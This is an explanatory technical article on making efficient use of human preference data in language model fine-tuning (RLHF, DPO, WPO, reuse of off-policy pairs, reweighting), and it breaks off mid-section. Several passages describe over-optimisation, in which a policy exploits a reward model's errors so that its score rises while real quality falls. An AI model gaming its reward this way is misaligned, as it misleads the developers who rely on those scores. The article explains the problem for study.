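# Efficient Use of Human Preference Data in Language Model Fine-Tuning, and Model Judges of Preference

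## What is preference fine-tuning, and why does the amount of human data matter?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. Developers first train a model to predict the next word over a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions, so developers usually train it further on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In preference fine-tuning, someone then reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like that one.

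Comparisons suit requests that have no answer key. A program can check a sum, and developers increasingly train on such checks directly, but no program can check whether a story is engaging. Most readers can still say which of two stories they prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; revised November 2026) gives as a core intuition behind the method that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. However, collecting comparisons takes a lot of human time, because a model needs at least thousands of them and each one requires careful reading.

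### How a preference pair comes about

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how such pairs are made. A team at the chip company NVIDIA took prompts that real users had sent to chatbots and generated two responses to each, using two different models from a pool of 17. Three to five annotators then compared the responses independently. Each annotator picked one of seven options (response 1 is much better, better or slightly better, the same three for response 2, or neither is valid) and wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words. Annotators could search the web but not use a language model.

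The team cleaned the raw verdicts by first discarding every item that any annotator had called invalid. For each remaining item, it kept the three verdicts closest to one another, dropped the item if those three were more than two points apart on the scale, and otherwise took their rounded average. It counted an average of zero as a tie and left ties out of training. Each usable pair therefore required at least three separate readings of the preceding conversation and two responses, which averaged about 1,700 characters each. The published set holds 40,476 items, including ties, from more than 6,400 annotators.

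Most training methods record only which response was preferred, and discard the strength of the preference and any written reasons for it. Lambert points out that "chosen" means only that one response was better than the other, and both may be wrong. People also often disagree about which response is better, which limits what any method can learn from the labels.

### From choices to scores: the two stages of RLHF

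To learn from choices, a training method needs some assumption about how choices arise. Nearly all the methods in this field use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

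Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the annotator prefers the first response, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If the first response scores one point higher, the probability is about 0.73, and if it scores three points higher, about 0.95. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability.

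Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses this assumption in two stages. The first stage fits a reward model, a network that gives a response a numerical score. Developers often build it from the language model itself by adding a final layer that outputs a single number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

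$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\phi$ the reward model's parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the preference pairs. The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one.

The second stage trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

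$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as the policy $\pi_\theta$ moves away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy can start producing kinds of response on which the reward model was never accurate, and the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. This is called over-optimisation.

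Human choices enter only in the first stage. The trained reward model can then score any number of new responses, so a fixed set of human labels guides training on far more text than the annotators read. How well this works depends on how accurately the reward model scores responses unlike the ones the annotators saw.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF means training and running several large models at once, and it can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, which they named direct preference optimization, or DPO. Their starting point is that the RLHF objective above has a known best solution:

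$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies up those of high-scoring responses. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible response. Turning the equation round gives the score in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

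The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses in a pair, and since the Bradley-Terry model looks only at the difference between scores, it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing except the policy, the reference model and the preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

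- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one (the letters stand for "winner" and "loser").
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the policy, whose parameters $\theta$ training adjusts. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the frozen reference model.
- $h_\theta(x,y)$ is the log-ratio of a response: the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. It is positive when training has made the response likelier.
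- $\beta$ plays the part it had in RLHF: a larger value holds the policy closer to the reference model.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\log$ the natural logarithm, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all preference pairs.

The whole expression inside $\sigma$ is the implicit reward margin, which measures how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model.

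Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, partway through training, one pair has a log-ratio of +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected response. The policy then gives the chosen response about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and the rejected response about 0.37 times. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, so the modelled probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(0.3)$, about 0.57, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3)$, about 0.55. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model were identical, the margin was 0, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was about 0.69.

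With such a small $\beta$, a large shift in the model's behaviour counts as only a mild preference. The two log-ratios would have to differ by about 22 for the modelled probability to reach 0.9. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so values of −1 and −4 give the same margin of 0.3, even though the chosen response has become less likely than it was before training. Each pair influences the model less as its margin grows, and several later methods change this weighting.

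### Where the responses come from, and when

The usefulness of a given number of labels also depends on whether the data is on-policy or off-policy. On-policy data consists of responses sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy data comes from another model or an earlier version of the same one. In practice people use "on-policy" loosely, and Lambert notes that in preference work it often covers responses from any recent model in the same family. HelpSteer3-Preference is off-policy for nearly everyone who trains on it, since its responses come from 17 models dating from 2024 or earlier.

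The second distinction is when the developer gathers choices relative to training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes three options for RLHF. In offline training, the developer gathers all the choices on responses from the initial model, then fits the reward model, then trains the policy. In periodic training, the developer stops at intervals to gather new choices on the latest policy's responses. In online training, the developer updates both the reward model and the policy after every small batch of choices, 64 in this study.

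Researchers mostly compare such schedules by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's responses to another's. Some average the judge's preference probabilities instead of counting verdicts, but in both cases 50% means the judge favors neither model overall. In most recent work the judge is a model judge, a language model that researchers ask to score a response or to pick the better of two. Researchers call its verdicts AI feedback when they use them as training labels.

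Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how often the model that generates the responses needs to be updated during training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on user prompts and varied only the number of training steps between updates. They used an existing reward model instead of human raters to score each batch of responses and pair the best with the worst. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with a version of GPT-4 as judge and an adjustment for response length, the starting model had a win rate of 27.3%. Offline DPO, which never updates the generator, raised it to 53.2%, and fully online DPO, which updates it at every step, raised it to 83.1%. Updating every ten steps gave 81.6%, nearly the full benefit.

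With GPT-4o as a second judge, the same online model had a win rate of 60.1% and the offline model had 38.3%. The online model still ranked higher, but a 23-point drop from changing the judge is a good reason to treat any win rate as specific to the judge and opponent used.

Off-policy data can contain better responses than the policy would write. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the quality of the chosen responses largely determined how well DPO worked. Still, the gap that Lanchantin and colleagues measured is large, which is a problem for anyone who relies on human annotators. Unlike a reward model, they cannot label new responses at every step, and the pairs they have already labelled become outdated as the policy changes.

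### What human comparisons cost

Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs around a dollar or more, and in some cases over ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong model costs less than one cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates 1.30 to 1.55 dollars per sample by dividing the crowdworker bill of a 2022 project, at least 60,000 dollars, by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples it produced. That figure therefore reflects 2022 wages and covers only annotators' pay. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward-model project, gives a lower figure of 0.10 to 0.70 dollars per pair, with each pair taking between ten seconds and five minutes.

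These estimates differ by up to a factor of a hundred. Much of the difference probably comes from who does the judging. A crowdworker can quickly compare two conversational replies, whereas Wang and colleagues required software engineering experience for their coding items and a relevant degree for their science items.

Collecting human labels also takes time. The Skywork annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. A commercial contract is faster but needs planning. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth about half a million dollars, the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches while both sides settle the instructions. Vendors schedule their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a team that finds its model has changed cannot simply ask for the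 data later.

Developers have mostly stopped publishing how many comparisons they use to train a model, and the best-known figures date from 2022 and 2023. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, collected them from the documentation of six model families. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI gathered rankings of responses to about 51,000 prompts, of which about 10,000 came from hired labellers and 41,000 from customers. Each ranking covered four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs before ties are removed. Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, also from 2022, holds about 160,000 pairs. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. For later models in these families, from GPT-4 to Qwen 3, Chalkidis found no comparable count.

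NVIDIA is the main recent exception. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained its reward model on 82,000 preference pairs. The mix included two human-labelled sets, HelpSteer2 (about 10,000 samples) and HelpSteer3 (about 40,000 before ties were removed). It also included pairs made by prompting a stronger model to write bad responses and a weaker model to write good ones. The total is a small fraction of Meta's in 2023, but the difference is not a measured gain in efficiency, because the models, goals and budgets also differ.

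Developers still use RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes it as a distinct stage after training on checkable tasks. Six months later, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes using RLHF, with newly collected preference data, to train the model that teaches the final one how to chat. According to Lambert, leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

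The amount of human data matters because a small amount may not improve a model and can even make it worse. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human-labelled pairs, using supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses and then DPO. Models trained on 76 to 769 helpfulness pairs from HelpSteer3, priced at $100 to $1,000, stayed close to the untrained baseline. They became competitive only at 10,000 pairs, or $13,000. On summarisation, the win rate of one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, against reference summaries fell from 0.41 to 0.20 after 230 human-labelled pairs, recovered at about 6,000, and reached 0.52 at 10,000. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, was the judge throughout, and each figure averages only two training runs, but a change that large is unlikely to be noise. The researchers suggest that a little fine-tuning damaged a skill the model already had, before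 there was enough data to improve it.

### Two ways to need fewer human choices

One response to these costs is to learn more from each human choice. A developer can reuse comparisons made for older models, give some pairs more weight, drop pairs that teach little or mislead, or choose more carefully which comparisons to show annotators. The largest claimed saving comes from Asghari and colleagues, whose online method used fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000.

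The other response is to ask people less often and let a model judge choose instead. This is appealing mostly because it is cheaper. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of generating and labelling a helpfulness pair by machine at about one cent, so the 1,000 dollars that buys 769 human-labelled pairs buys roughly 98,000 machine-made ones. Whether training on those pairs has the same effect depends on how closely the judge's preferences match people's.

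The two approaches overlap in the experiment by Asghari and colleagues, which used a model in place of human annotators. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, made all the choices during training and then supplied the win rates. The tenfold saving is therefore in simulated labels, and how much of it would remain with human annotators depends on how closely the reward model imitates them.

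## Can old preference data be used again?

A developer can reuse preference pairs in three ways. They can train a model on the same pairs more than once, or train a new model on pairs of responses written by an older or different model. They can also fit a reward model to the pairs once and use it to label fresh responses from each new model.

Old preference data can be reused without collecting new human choices, but each method has a risk. A policy trained repeatedly on the same pairs can overfit, learning those particular pairs instead of what made the chosen responses better. Pairs from another model may contain text that the policy would hardly ever write. A reward model trained on old pairs can score the policy's new responses, but its scores become less reliable as those responses differ more from the ones people compared.

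### Several passes over the same pairs

DPO training often stops after one epoch, or full pass over the dataset, and extra epochs usually add little. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) used DPO to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to avoid a forbidden topic. The model's success rate rose from 65.6% to 80.2% after one epoch, then to 81.2% after two and 82.8% after three. Across twelve runs with different settings in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), accuracy on held-out data averaged 79.3% after one epoch, 80.0% after two and 79.5% after three. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024), which adds written reasons to the preference pairs, reports no gain from a second or third epoch.

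The DPO loss explains part of this. It weights each pair's gradient in proportion to $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the pair's implicit reward margin. This weight is 0.5 at the start of training and about 0.05 once the margin reaches 3, so pairs the model has already learned have little effect in later passes. However, the weight never reaches zero, and the model can keep widening the margin by memorising the wording of the two responses.

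NVIDIA had this problem with an earlier model. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the model tended to overfit when DPO ran for long enough, and a gain on a conversation benchmark usually came with a loss elsewhere, for example on a test of general knowledge. The report attributes this to DPO ignoring how much better the chosen response was. DPO keeps lowering the probability of a rejected response even if it was nearly as good, and the model "unlearns" something useful. NVIDIA trained for one epoch. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) describes a related problem with methods that learn only from differences between responses. These methods often make both responses less likely, and the lost probability moves to text outside the dataset, which nobody has judged.

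Stopping after one epoch does not always prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation with DPO and two similar losses, in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that it can begin before the first epoch ends. Small datasets can also need more than one pass. The experiments in *D2PO* (2024) started from sets of 1,600 pairs, and the reward models usually needed one to three epochs, although earlier work had found one epoch best. The sensible rule is to save the model at intervals and use held-out data to choose when to stop.

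Building more pairs from the same prompts is a less obvious form of repetition. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. The chosen response was Shakespeare's own text and the rejected one was the model's attempt. With 65 pairs from 65 sonnets, DPO raised the overlap with the original by 0.28 points on a 100-point scale, but scores varied by about that much between random seeds, so the gain may be noise. With up to five rejected attempts per sonnet, or 325 pairs in total, DPO gave no gain, and the best version of the model was the one from before DPO began. The model is tiny and no person compared the responses, but the result is a reason not to treat more pairs as more data when the number of distinct prompts has not grown.

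### Reusing samples within reinforcement learning

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) include an experiment on a different kind of reuse in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, which later papers on old and new data regularly cite. The policy generated responses, a reward model scored them, and the researchers varied how many training updates they made on each batch before sampling a new one. They used a synthetic task in which shorter responses were better, so they could measure true quality exactly.

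With proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm, eight updates per sample did about as well as one. The researchers also tried best-of-N training, in which the policy writes several responses and learns to imitate the highest-scoring one. For the same number of samples, two updates per sample did better than one, but heavy reuse could make results worse. They think a safeguard in PPO explains the difference. PPO compares a response's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that wrote it, and ignores the response once the two probabilities are too far apart. Best-of-N training has no such safeguard, so old samples keep pulling the policy back towards its earlier behavior.

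These scores came from a model rating recently sampled responses, not from stored human comparisons. DPO, as usually run on a fixed dataset, also has no equivalent of PPO's filter, so the result does not show that eight passes over human comparisons are safe.

The same study also found that training on stale samples was slower and worse when the best responses were ones the starting model rarely wrote, but staleness hardly mattered when those responses were already typical of the model. Whether the old responses in stored pairs are still useful therefore depends on how much the model has to change.

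### Pairs that another model wrote

DPO raises and lowers the probabilities of the exact responses in its preference pairs. If the new model would almost never write either response in a pair, changing their probabilities may have little effect on its actual outputs. The model also learns little from a pair that contrasts a correct answer with a mistake it no longer makes.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, measure this mismatch with a consistency weight, which they take from an earlier method:

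$$w = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p_t}{q_t}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad q_t = \sum_{v} p_t(v)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response, and $p_t$ is the probability that the policy gives to the $t$-th token, given the prompt and everything before it. The policy gives each possible token $v$ at that point a probability $p_t(v)$, so $q_t$ is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy. If $q_t$ is 0.5 and the old response's token has a probability of 0.3, the ratio $p_t/q_t$ is 0.6. The weight is the geometric mean of these ratios over the whole response. It is usually above 0.9 for a model's own responses and below 0.6 for those of other models. Some methods multiply the loss by this weight, which makes them reweighting methods.

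Responses from another model may match the model being trained less closely, but they may also be better. Wang, Li and colleagues compared preference pairs from Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, with pairs from the model being trained. In both cases, a reward model picked the best and worst of five responses. The larger model's pairs were clearly better for training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. For Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, whose developers had already tuned them thoroughly to follow instructions, the models' own pairs were better.

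*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split with stored responses. It used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 prompts with responses from many models, and had a small model relabel the pairs. The stored pairs helped Zephyr, another lightly tuned Mistral model, more than twice as much as its own responses did, but helped Llama-3 only a third as much. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) made the same kind of comparison on UltraFeedback with two other Llama-based models and found almost no overall difference.

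The table shows gains over the starting model in length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percentage points. All three studies used UltraFeedback prompts, and a version of GPT-4 judged the results.

| Study | Starting model | Who wrote the other pairs | Gain from those pairs | Gain from the model's own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, lightly tuned | Many models | 12.7 | 5.6 |
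| Sun and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Many models | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B | 24.3 | 25.5 |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B-it | Qwen2.5-72B | 17.9 | 20.5 |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B-it | Athene-70B | 9.3 | 20.5 |
| Li and Khashabi | Tülu-3-8B-SFT, lightly tuned | Many models | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Li and Khashabi | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Many models | 3.5 | 2.9 |

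The two Llama-3-8B-Instruct rows are the most informative. Pairs from Qwen2.5-72B gave 95% of the benefit of the model's own responses, while the older, mixed responses gave 33%. The studies used different labelling models and built their pairs differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that off-policy pairs lose little of the benefit when the model that wrote the responses is good enough. But in the Athene-70B row, pairs from another large model gave less than half the benefit, so size alone is evidently a poor guide to which models' pairs will transfer.

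Models, rather than people, supplied every label behind these figures, so the studies test whether old *responses* are still useful and provide much less evidence about old human choices.

Matrenok and colleagues studied the same question by tuning the data source for each training method. They tried three kinds of pairs: the stored ones, the best and worst of six responses regenerated by the starting model, and a random two of those six. They tested each kind with and without first doing supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. They call the regenerated responses "off-policy", though most other papers would call them on-policy. On Magpie-Air, whose responses came from a stronger model than the ones they trained, most methods did best with the stored pairs. On UltraFeedback, whose responses were worse than the starting models' own, most did best with regenerated ones.

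The UltraFeedback responses were poor training examples for these models. In the supervised round, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the chosen responses cut its AlpacaEval win rate from 18.1% to 9.8%, while the same step on Magpie-Air raised it to 23.0%.

They also found that the answer depends on $\beta$, which sets how closely the policy must stay to the reference model. With their own method on Magpie-Air, regenerated responses were better at $\beta = 0.1$, while stored ones gave the best result overall at 0.003. A policy that has to stay close to the reference model cannot make much use of another model's text. However, the researchers warn that combining such a loose setting with stored data would be unstable in a large training run that has to preserve many skills.

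The most negative result comes from *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026), which trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs written by a 3-billion-parameter model and tested it on language and knowledge tasks in seven languages. The largest gain was 1.7 points, compared with 3.6 when EuroLLM-9B trained on its own responses. The researchers attribute the difference to which model wrote the data, not to the data's quality. That is hard to accept, because the other model was smaller, so its responses were probably worse as well as unfamiliar. The gains were also small in both cases, averaging about 0.4 points with the model's own responses and 0.2 with the smaller model's when all seven languages were trained together.

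Which data works better also depends on the task. In Li and Khashabi's experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on the model's own responses gave a win rate 5.7 points higher than training on stored responses for mathematics prompts, and 7.0 points higher for coding. Stored responses were better by 2.9 points for creative writing and 3.3 for personal recommendations. This may be because the stored responses came from many models and so cover more ways to write a good story than one model's samples do.

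### Fitting a reward model once

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) explains that reusing pairs through a reward model, as RLHF does, takes more computation than DPO. However, the responses used in training always come from the current policy. Tajwar and colleagues found that sampling from the policy generally improved results, even when the reward model was trained on the same preference data as the offline methods.

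The weakness is that the reward model's errors stay fixed while the policy keeps changing. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this using a "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels and optimised against it. Optimising too far could lower the gold score, and the relationship between the two scores changed smoothly with the size of the second model. Real annotators were too expensive for this experiment, so the results describe how well one reward model approximates another.

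Within those limits, a reward model can extend old preferences to other languages. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model trained only on English preferences, though its underlying language model was multilingual. It scored 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts in every language, and they built DPO pairs from the scores. The resulting EuroLLM-9B beat its starting version in all seven languages, with win rates of 54% to 58% according to one model judge and 51% to 57% according to another. Results for the 3-billion-parameter model were less certain. The first judge preferred the trained version in every language, but the second gave it win rates slightly below 50% in Danish and English.

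The same team then tried online training, in which the reward model scored new responses as the policy changed. Scores on Danish tasks stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model's, while offline training raised them by about 0.6. The team suspects the policy learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Lanchantin and colleagues, by contrast, found a very large advantage for online training with an existing reward model. The Danish test covered one language with fewer samples per prompt, so it is weak evidence against online training in general. But the large advantage was measured by a model judge's win rates, which can rise without any improvement on tasks that have right answers.

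### When reuse is safe

One epoch over old pairs is a reasonable default. In the small tests above, a second or third epoch neither helped nor hurt much, and effort is better spent on new prompts than on more passes or more pairs per prompt.

Whether pairs from another model are worth reusing depends mainly on whether the stored responses are better than what the new model writes. Sun and colleagues test this by taking two stored responses and two fresh ones for each prompt, comparing each stored response with each fresh one, and training on whichever group wins more often. Fresh responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. The test picked the better data in eight of nine cases across these three models. The same small labelling model made the comparisons, but a developer could have people judge responses to a few hundred prompts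 instead, which is far cheaper than collecting a new dataset.

Whether old preference data is useful can change during training. After one round on stored pairs, Zephyr's own responses won 66% of comparisons, and a second round on its own responses brought its win rate to 33.3%, compared with only 19.2% after two rounds on its own responses. Stored pairs therefore work well as a first stage for a weak starting model. Llama-3 did best with its own responses in both rounds.

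Developers can combine stored and fresh data. Li and Khashabi found that, for the same number of pairs, an equal mix of stored and fresh pairs beat either alone for both of their models, by 1.5 to 6.4 points on UltraFeedback. Wang, Li and colleagues mixed sources within a single response, with the larger model writing the first two to eight tokens and the policy writing the rest. For Gemma-2, this raised the win rate from 68.4% with purely fresh responses to 71.9%, and the consistency weight barely fell.

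The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on Liquid AI's family of models, describes starting with about a million existing conversations and adding five fresh responses to each. When a stored response and a fresh one tied, the developers kept the fresh one to limit the mismatch. After filtering, about 700,000 conversations remained.

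## How does reweighting change what a model learns from the same pairs?

Reweighting makes some preference pairs, or some words within a response, count for more in training than others. The pairs and their labels stay the same, so it needs no further human labeling. Researchers use it to make stored pairs act more like fresh ones, to focus training on the words that made a response better or worse, and to limit the harm from wrong labels. Ordinary DPO already weights pairs unequally, so each of these uses changes an existing weighting.

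### The weight already inside DPO

Let $m$ stand for the implicit reward margin of a pair, so that the pair's DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Training moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is the opposite of the gradient. The chain rule splits the gradient into two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\big[-\log \sigma(m)\big] = -\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta m, \qquad \nabla_\theta m = \beta\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

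The first equation holds because the derivative of $\log\sigma(m)$ is $1-\sigma(m)$, which equals $\sigma(-m)$. The reference model drops out of the second because it is frozen. Putting the two together and averaging over all pairs gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]\Big]$$

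The inner bracket sets the direction of the update, which raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight. For the earlier example pair, with a margin of 0.3, the weight is about 0.43. If the policy has raised the probability of the rejected response much more than that of the chosen one, the margin might be −3 and the weight 0.95. At a margin of +3, the weight is 0.05. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

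How much the weights differ depends on $\beta$. If two log-ratios differ by 30, the margin is 3 at $\beta = 0.1$ but only 0.3 at $\beta = 0.01$, which several studies use. When $\beta$ is that low, most pairs keep a weight fairly close to 0.5.

A large negative margin may mean that the model still has something to learn from the pair. It may also mean that the annotator picked the wrong response, or that the model would never write either one. DPO gives the pair the same large weight in all these cases.

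### Favouring responses the policy would write

Importance weighting is a standard statistical correction for data that came from the wrong source. To train as though the current policy $\pi_\theta$ had written responses that came from an older model $\mu$, a developer gives each response $y$ the weight $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$. A response counts double if the policy is twice as likely as the older model to write it.

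The correction is right on average but unstable for long responses. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences compound. If the policy gives every token a probability 2% higher than the older model did, the weight is about 7 after 100 tokens and about 400 million after 1,000. *VESPO* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning on old samples, notes that the variance of the weights grows exponentially with length. This makes the plain version impractical, because a handful of responses would dominate every update. Developers often cannot apply the correction to stored preference pairs at all, because they cannot compute $\mu$ for responses from a closed model such as GPT-4.

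Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, avoid $\mu$ with a thought experiment. Suppose the policy kept writing pairs of responses at random, and the developer kept a pair only if it happened to be in the dataset, where its label is known. Each stored pair would then turn up in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. Nobody has to run this procedure, since multiplying each pair's loss by that product has the same effect. The raw products are tiny and vary enormously, so the researchers replace each response's probability with its geometric mean per token:

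$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma(m)\big], \qquad w(x,y) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the response and $y_{<t}$ is everything before token $t$. Training treats the weights as constants at each step, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by making both responses less likely.

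A remaining problem is that even the policy's own responses have low token probabilities when a prompt allows many reasonable answers. The default version of WPO therefore divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy. This gives the consistency weight later reused in InCo-DPO.

Suppose two pairs both have a margin of 0.3, so DPO treats them alike. Suppose also that a token sampled from the policy has an average probability of 0.6 throughout.

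| | Likely pair | Unlikely pair |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability, chosen response | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Mean token probability, rejected response | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| The same two after dividing by 0.6 | 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.50 and 0.40 |
| WPO weight (their product) | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| WPO weight times the DPO weight of 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The likely pair now has just over four times the influence of the unlikely one. If each response were 100 tokens long, the ratio without the geometric mean would be about $10^{63}$ to 1, and the unlikely pair would have virtually no effect. The two kinds of weight also interact. If the unlikely pair had a margin of −3, its total weight would be 0.19, still about half that of the likely pair.

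Zhou and colleagues tested different versions of the weight on a lightly tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs written by other models. DPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 20.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The plain geometric mean raised it to 22.0%, and dividing by the average token probability raised it to 24.4%, so that correction produced most of the gain.

They also found that weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as weighting by both, while weighting by the chosen response alone did worse than DPO in most settings. A plausible reason is that a good response can be worth imitating even if the policy would not have written it, but lowering the probability of text that the policy never produces changes little.

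This points to a weakness in WPO, which gives less weight to a stronger model's stored responses when the policy is unlikely to produce them, even though they may be better than anything the policy writes. WPO also doesn't replace fresh data. When the researchers sampled new responses from the starting model, added one from GPT-4 Turbo for each prompt and had GPT-4 Turbo label them, plain DPO reached 37.9%, far above WPO on the old pairs.

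*VESPO* points out that the geometric mean gives the same weight to two responses with the same token statistics but different lengths, although their true importance weights differ. WPO is therefore better understood as a stable rule of thumb than as a correction that makes old data equivalent to new.

### Weighting tokens within a response

A rejected response is rarely bad all the way through. A solution to a mathematics problem may be correct until its last line, yet DPO lowers the probability of every line. This happens because the log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, each counted equally. Token-level methods put a weight $a_t$ on each term:

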